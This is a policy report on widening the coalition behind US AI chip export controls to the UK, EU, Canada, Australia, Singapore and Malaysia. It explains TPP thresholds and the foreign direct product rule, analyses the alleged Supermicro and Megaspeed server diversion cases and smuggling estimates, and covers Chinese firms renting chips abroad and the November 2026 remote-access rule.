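# Widening the AI chip export control coalition to the UK, EU, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Malaysia: obstacles and diversion routes

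## What do AI chip export controls restrict, and why does it matter who joins?

Export controls require a government's permission before certain goods, software or know-how leave a country. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), to keep the most powerful ones, and the machines that make them, away from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these rules, argues that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems.

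No country makes AI chips alone. American firms design most of them, a Taiwanese company fabricates them with Dutch, Japanese and American machines, South Korean firms supply much of the memory, and data centres on every continent use them. US controls therefore depend on what other governments do. The UK, the EU, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Malaysia have different roles in this supply chain, so Washington would want different things from each.

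### Which chips fall under the controls

An AI chip is a processor designed to do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. Data centres usually buy them already mounted in servers, often eight per server, with memory and networking equipment. The US control list has one entry for the chips, 3A090, and another for computers that contain them, 4A090, so a controlled chip is still controlled when it is inside a server.

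BIS draws the line with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) that the chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers going into the multiplication. Nvidia's H100, the chip behind much of the AI boom of 2023 and 2024, performs about 494.5 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast and the answer comes out the same. (Nvidia's brochures advertise speeds twice as high, but those assume a shortcut that skips zeros, and the rule ignores it.)

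A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest part of 3A090. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under this part if its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the relevant silicon in square millimetres. Without this second test, a buyer could combine many small, efficient chips that each fell below the 4,800 threshold. Another part of 3A090 covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips, in most cases those with a TPP of at least 2,400.

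Nvidia has designed chips to stay under the thresholds. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the sequence. After the October 2022 rule, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers by cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. BIS responded in 2023 by counting processing power and density instead, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia then released the H20, which performs 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, giving it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. In 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20 too, and in August it approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

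An export licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a particular use. A chip above the TPP threshold may need a licence, and BIS decides whether to grant one under a separate policy. For years the policy for China was a "presumption of denial", which in practice was close to a ban. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, then its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a 25% payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, but not for more powerful chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation.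 A foreign government asked to help enforce the controls would therefore be enforcing rules that Washington has changed several times, making them sometimes stricter and sometimes looser.

### How US law follows a chip abroad

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on dual-use goods, still apply to a product after it has left the country, unlike most countries' customs laws. If a distributor in California sells a server to a reseller in Singapore, that shipment is an export. If the reseller sends the server on to a data centre in Malaysia, that is a re-export. If the data centre's owner later sells it to another company in Malaysia, or the server's intended use changes, that is a transfer (in-country). Any of these steps can require a US licence, and whoever takes the step must obtain it, whether or not they are American.

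Whether an export needs a licence depends on the destination and the buyer. China is in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. Since November 2023, the requirement has also depended on where the buyer is headquartered. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that BIS restated this in May 2026 guidance, under which a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for these chips even if it takes delivery in Singapore or Malaysia. Until November 2026, a buyer without such a parent could receive them in either country without a licence, which gave Chinese purchasers a reason to order through an intermediary.

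Transshipment is the routing of goods through an intermediate country on their way to another. It is mostly lawful, and ports such as Singapore's depend on it. Diversion is the transfer of a controlled item to a destination or user that its licence or paperwork does not permit. It can happen without a server leaving the building, if the owner quietly hands it to a prohibited user. A customs officer watching for transshipment will therefore see a lot of lawful trade and miss diversion that involves no shipment.

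For years, the controls did not cover renting time on a chip over a network. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A November 2026 rule has since extended the controls to some remote access.

### What the foreign direct product rule supplies, and what it lacks

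The obvious weakness in a US export law is that the chips are seldom made in the United States. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, contract manufacturers there and elsewhere build them into servers, and the servers can go from factory to customer without entering the United States.

The United States controls foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule, which dates in its earliest form from 1959. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which even one "major component" is itself the direct product of such technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. For AI chips, the item must also meet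 the criteria of 3A090, 4A090 or a few related entries, and have a destination within the rule's scope. That scope is now worldwide, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS may require a licence to sell an item that is subject to the EAR, but not every such sale needs one.

The rule reaches so far because American companies are the only or dominant suppliers of several kinds of chipmaking equipment that every leading factory uses, including machines that deposit and etch the layers of a chip. BIS used this leverage in 2020, when it extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, without needing a treaty or the approval of a foreign parliament. A chipmaker that ignored the rule would have risked losing its supply of American machines, parts and software,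 a much larger loss than Huawei's business.

US regulations can make a sale between two foreign companies unlawful under US law, but they can't give US officials the power to enforce that law on foreign soil. US customs officers can open a crate in Los Angeles but not in Port Klang, Malaysia. American prosecutors can charge a Malaysian or a Singaporean, but local police must make the arrest, and countries commonly extradite only for conduct that is also a crime under their own law. Company registries, banks and logistics firms abroad hold the records that would show who really owned the buyer, who paid, and where the freight forwarder sent the goods. BIS sends officers to check that licensed goods are where they should be, but it needs the host government's cooperation. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China.

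Records matter because much of US export law depends on what the seller knew. A company that ships to a reseller can argue in its defence that it didn't know the goods would go on to China, and the evidence to disprove this is often in a third country.

US law has some force abroad because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can place a foreign firm on its Entity List, which cuts the firm off from controlled American goods. Large companies fear this, but the threat works less well on a trading company set up to handle one order and dissolved a few months later. The local government can use its company registry and police against such a firm, powers that Washington lacks. BIS in effect acknowledged that enforcement depends on local governments in its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which includes a warning of trade penalties for countries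 that "tolerate evasion".

### The coalition so far

The controls that the United States imposed on 7 October 2022 restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the computers containing them. They also restricted the equipment for making advanced chips, so that China could not produce its own instead. The United States consulted allies before imposing the controls but acted without them.

*Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank with good access to the officials involved, gives the best account of why the United States acted before its allies. Chinese factories were buying equipment as fast as they could in anticipation of controls, and waiting would have let them buy more. The Biden administration also wanted to show allies that it would not ask them to bear costs it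 had declined to bear itself. But going first was risky. The rule named 11 types of equipment for which no foreign substitute existed. Dutch and Japanese firms had stayed out of these product lines because American competitors were too strong, but they might have entered once the Americans had to leave the Chinese market. US companies would then have lost revenue and gained stronger rivals, while China would have lost very little. CSIS judged that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Those figures are informed guesses that have not been tested, but it is hard to dispute that such help would make replacement faster.

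Washington also wanted to keep China from buying lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern onto the silicon, but it needed other countries' help. Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99% of the world market for the main types in 2019. The Dutch government had already stopped licensing exports to China of the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, that year. The unresolved issue was whether to restrict the older deep ultraviolet machines, some of which can still make advanced chips.

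In late January 2023 the three governments reached an agreement, which some officials preferred to call an "understanding", but published no text. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* describes how the Dutch and Japanese governments then acted through national law. In March the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands would control certain deep ultraviolet systems. Japan announced licence requirements for exports of 23 types of equipment to all destinations, starting in July. Neither government named China or mentioned an agreement with the United States, probably to give Beijing less cause to retaliate. Both had to fit the new controls into systems built largely around the Wassenaar Arrangement, a body that agrees control lists by consensus. Taiwan simply said publicly that it would support enforcement of the US foreign direct product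 rule.

This coalition is real, but it covers only the machines that make chips. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to hold back their own equipment and not to supply replacements for American equipment. Their commitments do not cover an Nvidia server sold in Kuala Lumpur. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the equipment controls again, adding new foreign direct product rules and controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

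### Makers, hosts and hubs

Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress without the allies that produce memory chips and manufacturing equipment. This is persuasive for equipment and memory, but Park leaves out the countries that make neither, which are often the ones that matter for controls on finished chips.

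Equipment controls fail when a rival supplier fills the order, so preventing this takes agreement among the handful of governments whose companies could do so. The machines are hard to lose track of because they are huge and need regular service from their makers. Rival suppliers outside China have so far been less of a threat to chip controls, since the leading designs are American and US law already covers their sale. Chip controls fail instead when chips are diverted after the first sale. A server fits on a pallet and works for whoever plugs it in, so stopping diversion takes governments that can see where servers go, whether or not they have a chip industry.

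A country can therefore matter because it makes equipment or components, hosts data centres, or serves as a hub through which goods or invoices pass. A company in a billing hub can order servers and receive the invoice while the servers ship directly to another country. The six jurisdictions divide roughly as follows.

| Jurisdiction | Maker | Host | Transit or billing hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Main role: Dutch lithography, German optics and lasers | Substantial | Some, through its large ports and airports |
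| UK | Chip designs, some specialist equipment | Main role | Minor |
| Canada | Small | Main role | Minor |
| Australia | Small | Main role | Minor |
| Singapore | Chip fabrication, equipment assembly | Substantial, but short of land and power | Main role |
| Malaysia | Chip assembly, testing and packaging | Main role, centred on Johor | Substantial |

Of the six, only the EU could seriously weaken controls on chipmaking equipment by refusing to join, and the Netherlands, the member state that matters most for this equipment, has already acted. The UK, Canada and Australia have less to withhold, but they can help by monitoring their own data centres and trading companies and forbidding diversion through them. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security named five places with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and none was the UK, Canada, Australia or an EU country. Countries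 with little diversion today may still attract more as smugglers' other routes close.

Singapore and Malaysia were both on that list. Malaysia poses a separate difficulty as a host, because a Chinese company can use chips there without shipping them any further. Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported on whether Chinese AI firms with operations in countries like Malaysia had obtained Blackwell processors through overseas subsidiaries without the required licences. Singapore matters more for its trading companies, freight business and role as a billing location, which a buyer needs to disguise a server's Chinese destination.

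## How have restricted servers reached China through third countries?

The most detailed public account of how AI servers reach China comes from a criminal case in Manhattan. The case concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Most of the account is still allegation from an indictment, which a grand jury issues after hearing only the prosecution and finding probable cause. Of the four people charged so far, one has pleaded guilty, one has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and two are fugitives.

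### The route that prosecutors allege

In March 2026 prosecutors unsealed charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified only as "Company-1", to order servers from Super Micro as though for Company-1's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 then used a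 logistics firm to repack the servers and send them to China without a US licence. The earlier steps would have looked like ordinary trade to anyone who believed Company-1 was keeping the servers. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives falsified records to convince Super Micro that it was.

In March, prosecutors alleged that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Super Micro had sold the servers in that second group to Company-1, so the $510 million is part of the $2.5 billion. News reports often give $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted servers. Prosecutors evidently think that far more than $510 million worth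 reached China, and in December they described the whole scheme as one to divert over $2.5 billion worth, but $510 million is the amount they have publicly tied to particular dates.

Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, reports that Company-1 became one of Super Micro's 15 largest buyers. Super Micro audited it in August 2025, and the US Commerce Department later inspected its purchases. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out to deceive both sets of inspectors. The audit came about three months after the spring shipments, so even an audit free of deception could have discovered that those servers were missing but could not have kept them out of China.

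### The guilty plea and the Megaspeed indictment

The March indictment charged each man with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods from the United States and to defraud the United States. The first charge carries up to 20 years in prison and the others up to five each.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to a court filing reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that he admitted the three original conspiracy counts and a fourth count of conspiracy to obstruct justice. The same summary dates the alleged start of the scheme to around October 2023, the month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to the chips Nvidia had redesigned for China.

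Sun's plea settles his own guilt and makes it hard to argue that there was no conspiracy. But American courts do not accept one defendant's plea as proof against another, so prosecutors must still show that Liaw knew where the servers were going and meant to break the law.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one and adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the owner and chief executive of a Chinese electronics company, as a defendant. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), prosecutors now allege that the defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, and its customers. Shao allegedly financed the purchases and coordinated the shipments to China. AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) reports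 that prosecutors link his company to both Megaspeed and the Chinese military, and calls the indictment the Trump administration's most definitive allegation yet that Megaspeed helped divert chips.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Super Micro's compliance staff, who check that sales are lawful, put a hold on the company in late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). That article is a summary produced with AI tools, and it gives more of the alleged chronology than other reports do. Sun allegedly told Liaw that the compliance checks had kept Megaspeed from becoming a customer. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company and texted him that Megaspeed was the real buyer. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sale list in June 2025.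 Prosecutors say that in July Liaw was urging Shao to order another 256 servers.

If this is right, the US government, the server maker and the chip designer all distrusted Megaspeed by mid-2025, but an insider could still try to supply it by putting another company's name on the order. The alleged use of a Japanese company also matters for a wider coalition, because Japan had by then restricted exports of its own chipmaking equipment for almost two years, but those controls did not cover a Japanese firm's purchase of American servers.

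### What the accused and the companies say

Liaw's lawyers declined to comment on the December charges, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed* (2026), which draws on Reuters. Chang and Shao are not in US custody. According to AP, the authorities think Shao is in China, and the news agency could not establish whether a lawyer represents him.

Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. In November 2026 the company said it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures for complying with US export controls. It has also said it is running an internal investigation. Singapore has its own inquiry. The week before the new indictment, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but he promised to look further. Nvidia has since said it is cooperating with the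 government.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro either. The company pointed this out on the day of the first arrests, in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (Supermicro, 2026). A week later its chief executive wrote in *A Letter From CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) that the company appeared to be a victim of schemes that had deceived federal authorities and its own compliance team. In December the company blamed "three rogue individuals" and said it had blocked Megaspeed since February 2025. It had earlier said that Megaspeed was "never a customer", according to *Super Micro Gets Swept Up in Spreading Nvidia Scandal* (Duprey, 2026). That is compatible with the prosecution's account, in which Megaspeed's name stayed off the orders.

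The claim that Super Micro was a victim is harder to assess because Liaw, one of the alleged conspirators, was a founder and director. Prosecutors allege that compliance staff raised concerns about suspicious purchases and that Liaw pressed them to speed up their review. If so, some employees noticed the problem but lacked the authority to stop a more senior colleague. Gerut notes that Super Micro also pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting equipment to Iran.

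After Ernst & Young resigned as Super Micro's auditor in 2024, a new board member examined 11 export transactions that the accounting firm had flagged. The company said she saw no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls or knew that products might be diverted. According to the indictment, Company-1 was buying servers that year. Eleven transactions are a small sample, and a reviewer who relies on paperwork will approve a sale if the false documents are convincing. Two directors are now leading a new investigation with an outside law firm and forensic accountants.

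### Where responsibility gets lost

If Company-1 was in Singapore or Malaysia and had no Chinese parent, its orders needed no US licence at the time. The control would then have depended on private companies, each of which saw only part of the transaction.

| Party | What the controls need it to do | What prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Refuse customers it distrusts | Nvidia barred Megaspeed, but others ordered for it |
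| Server maker | Check the customer and refuse suspicious orders | Staff raised concerns, and a co-founder hurried them |
| Buyer on the invoice | State truthfully who will use the servers, and where | Company-1 posed as the user |
| Broker | Refuse to arrange unlawful sales | Sun helped to arrange them (he has pleaded guilty) |
| Freight firm | Refuse shipments that it knows are unlawful | A logistics firm repacked the servers and sent them on |
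| Inspectors | Confirm that the servers are where they should be | They came late, and the defendants tried to deceive them |

Each company in the chain gets its information from the one before it. Nvidia sells chips to an established server maker and may never deal with the final customer. The server maker relies on the buyer's statement about who will use the machines. A freight firm relies on what the sender declares, and a forwarder in Southeast Asia may never have seen the buyer's promises to a seller in California. In the Super Micro case, the Justice Department has not named the logistics firm as a defendant or said publicly whether it knew what it was carrying or that shipping it to China was prohibited.

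The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) address these gaps by defining knowledge broadly. They bar anyone from selling, financing, forwarding or transporting an item while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. "Knowledge" includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A freight firm can therefore break the rules without seeing a document that proves the diversion. But officials still have to show what the firm was aware of, and the evidence is often abroad.

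Tracing the money might reveal more about who the servers are for than tracing the shipments, because whoever pays for several hundred million dollars' worth of servers probably wants them. Prosecutors say that Shao's money paid for servers ordered in other companies' names. A seller paid by the expected buyer cannot easily find out who funded that buyer. The buyer's bank may know, but it answers to its own government's regulators.

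A second prosecution suggests that diverters do not need an insider at the manufacturer to try this. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026), published by a Maryland information-sharing centre, reproduces the Justice Department's charges against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. The three allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a Californian hardware company, intending to ship them to China through Thailand. The sums are far smaller than in the Super Micro case, and the conspiracy charge does not establish that any chips reached China. As in that case, though, the alleged plan was to present an American seller with a customer or destination in a third country when the chips were meant for China.

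In Taiwan, the host government intervened earlier. In May 2026 Supermicro (2026) said it had worked with the Taiwanese authorities to help prevent its systems being diverted to China. The company had an obvious interest in publicising this, because its co-founder had been arrested two months before.

In these cases, the servers or orders allegedly went, or were meant to go, through Taiwan, Japan, Thailand and at least one unnamed country in Southeast Asia. Diverters seem to need a plausible customer more than any particular country, so they could look for one elsewhere if a coalition watched only Singapore and Malaysia. But the court record is skewed towards cases with an American seller, American defendants or evidence in the US, because US prosecutors find those easiest to bring. A sale of Taiwanese-built servers by one Asian reseller to another could break the same rules and never come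 before a US court.

### How many chips get through?

The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 report on smuggling by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000, meaning they thought the true number was as likely to be above 140,000 as below it. Nobody can count the chips directly, so an estimate like this has to start from visible traces of the trade, such as press reports of particular sellers and orders, and then allow for operations that nobody has noticed. The range is wide because that allowance depends heavily on judgement.

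The Super Micro case offers a rough check. The prosecution's figures are in dollars, but they can be converted:

number of chips = (total value ÷ price per server) × chips per server

If each server held eight chips and cost $250,000 to $500,000, a plausible range for Nvidia servers of this period, Company-1's $2.5 billion in purchases would amount to 5,000 to 10,000 servers, or 40,000 to 80,000 chips, over two years. The $510 million worth of servers allegedly diverted in spring 2025 would contain roughly 8,000 to 16,000 chips.

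These are approximations, and the official statements do not establish the price per server. An FBI official spoke in March of "hundreds of servers" going to Chinese customers. If he meant the $510 million worth, each server cost more than $510,000, just above the top of the assumed range. If he meant the whole $2.5 billion, each cost more than $2.5 million, which would suggest that they were full racks with many more chips in each.

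Even so, the bottom of the CNAS range looks too low if the allegations are broadly true. At the assumed prices, 10,000 chips would cost about $310 million to $625 million. Company-1 alone would have reached 10,000 chips in 2024 if between an eighth and a quarter of its $2.5 billion in purchases were made that year and went on to China. Prosecutors have not published a year-by-year breakdown, but they say the buying took place in both years.

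The case is weaker evidence about the median. If Company-1 made half its purchases in 2024 and sent everything on to China, it would account for 20,000 to 40,000 chips. Reaching the median of 140,000 would take roughly four to seven operations of that size, or a much larger number of small ones. Company-1 was among the biggest customers of a major server maker, and it seems unlikely that many others like it escaped notice. However, it allegedly avoided effective action for more than a year despite an audit and a government inspection. A total in the high tens of thousands or low hundreds of thousands therefore seems reasonable for 2024, but one case cannot narrow the range much further.

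Estimates can also disagree because they measure different things. Some count physical chips, so an older A100 and a newer B200 each count as one. Others use "H100-equivalents", which weight each chip by its computing power. A B200 is worth more than two H100s when measured by total processing performance (TPP). As smugglers move to newer chips, the computing power they deliver can therefore rise while the number of chips falls. Some estimates cover a single year, while others cover all the chips that have accumulated in China since 2022. Some also include chips that Chinese companies use in foreign data centres, which involves no smuggling into China.

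Dividing the dollar total Chinese buyers paid by the list price can overstate the number of chips, because smuggled servers can sell for more than list price. A server may also be counted twice if it appears first in a press report about a broker and later in an indictment. Sales figures by country are of limited help because they may record where the invoice was sent rather than where the server went.

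Better data on how much separate investigations overlap would narrow the range. Biologists estimate fish populations by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. The same arithmetic could apply to smuggling networks. In a hypothetical case where journalists had identified 10 networks and investigators 8, with 4 on both lists, the estimated total would be 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20. If only one network appeared on both lists, it would be 80. The method assumes that the two groups search independently, but they read each other's published findings, and big networks are easier for both to find. Both problems increase the overlap and would make the estimate too low.

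Records from sellers would help more, because Nvidia and the server makers know which serial numbers they shipped and to whom. Checking a random sample of that hardware would show what fraction was missing from its declared location. The sample would have to be random because visiting only suspicious customers would overstate the rate of diversion across the market. Repair requests and software connections from inside China could provide further clues, though a careful smuggler would avoid both.

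The 2024 estimate is a poor guide to the present because, since January 2026, some Chinese buyers have been able to buy Nvidia's H200 legally, though not the more powerful Blackwell chips. Smuggling will probably shift towards Blackwell chips, which would raise the value of each diverted server. Liaw's trial could produce firmer figures for the earlier trade, since prosecutors will have to show a jury what was in the servers and where they went.

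## How do Chinese companies use restricted chips without importing them?

A Chinese company can buy chips through a subsidiary abroad and run them there, or rent time on chips in someone else's data centre. Its engineers in China then use the chips over a network, known as remote access, so nobody has to repack a server or falsify a shipping record. Buying through a subsidiary has required a US licence since November 2023, although exporters had some reason to doubt this for about a year. The United States had no specific licence requirement for renting until 19 November 2026.

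Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad on a large scale. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes several cases. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. Tencent agreed to rent 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips from a Japanese cloud company in a deal worth $1.2 billion. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In May 2026, Tan considered such rentals perfectly legal under US law.

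The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report, cites South China Morning Post figures that put remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These projections predate the US restrictions on renting. They also measure capacity, while the CNAS estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips covers one year's traffic, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, renting looks much larger than smuggling.

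### Buying through a subsidiary

The controls of October 2022 depended mainly on a chip's destination, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could order chips much as any other Singaporean buyer could. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed this by basing the licence requirement on where the buyer or its "ultimate parent" is headquartered. If a Beijing company owns a Cayman Islands company that owns a Singaporean one, the Singaporean company needs a licence too.

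This requirement later came into doubt for the most powerful chips. BIS had originally put it in a section of the regulations on end uses. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering those chips into a different section, as part of a new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, and exporters asked whether the older one had lapsed with it. The requirement for weaker chips was not in doubt, because the AI Diffusion Rule had not moved it.

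On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule never suspended the requirement. Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) reports that Beijing criticised the guidance, but that lawyers saw it as more of a clarification than a new restriction.

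The guidance let genuine data centre operators who otherwise complied with US rules keep using and servicing chips already in place "until further notice". But BIS also pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which a legal commentary on Mondaq suggests may signal closer enforcement. A Chinese subsidiary that bought chips during the year when the rules were in doubt might therefore have been able to keep running them, while the seller had a violation to report.

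The headquarters test depends on who owns the buyer, so a Malaysian or Japanese company with no Chinese parent could buy the same chips and rent all of them to ByteDance.

### Why a control on goods missed renting

An AI developer can use a chip on another continent, unlike an army, which has to receive a missile before firing it. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, made this point in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the AI Diffusion Rule.

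The EAR require licences for moving "items", meaning goods, software and technology. A company that rents computing power sends its data and programs to the data centre and gets results back, but the chip does not move or change owner. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that the EAR did not cover such services, and reaffirmed it in 2014. It also took the view that letting foreigners run a program on an American server was not an export, provided that they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

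BIS formed these views well before large language models existed. Today a renter can get back a complete AI model in the form of its weights, the numbers that training produces. The AI Diffusion Rule added a control on some model weights, but BIS never enforced it and removed it in November 2026. Stopping a Chinese company from training a model abroad therefore substitutes for stopping it from taking the finished model home.

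Tan notes that BIS could have attached remote-access conditions to its chip export licences but seldom did. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, as published in the Federal Register, does require buyers to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. But licence conditions don't apply to sales that need no licence, and until November a Japanese cloud company with no Chinese parent could buy B200s without one.

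Congress tried a more direct approach with the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed one version in 2024, which stalled in the Senate, and had passed a revised version by May 2026. Interest in the bill was growing in January, the same month the administration reopened H200 sales to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the combination as a mixed signal about what the United States wants.

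### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then acted without waiting for the Senate. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

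The rule's new section, § 744.24, requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre when the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or the other arms-embargoed countries. It does not redefine renting as an export. BIS calls the new section a "logical extension" of the headquarters requirement. The rule is not a ban, because BIS will review applications case by case.

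Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells Nvidia servers to a data centre in Sydney, which plans to rent them to Alibaba. Whether the server maker needs a licence depends first on what it knows. As in smuggling cases, it can't protect itself by not asking who will use the servers. BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including anyone who indirectly owns or controls those customers.

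It also depends on how much computing power Alibaba will get. The requirement applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across the chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,824, and a B200, which performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, has a TPP of 2,250 × 16, or 36,000. The limits are therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

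A renter could use up to about 758 H100s, which is about 95 eight-chip servers, or about 42 servers of the newer chips. The limit is the same for the H200, which has more memory than the H100 but the same processing power. The law firm Pillsbury puts the ceiling for case-by-case sales to China at a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 per chip, and a renter could use about 571 chips of that strength.

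The large rentals are far above the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s have a combined TPP of 540 million, 45 times the threshold. If INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips were B200s, their combined TPP was about 83 million, or about seven times the threshold.

A renter below the threshold can still train a large model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so 758 H100s could have trained V3 in about five months. V3 is old, and the leading models take far more computing power. But TPP measures speed, not the total amount of computing, so a renter who keeps 700 H100s for three years counts the same as one who keeps them for a week.

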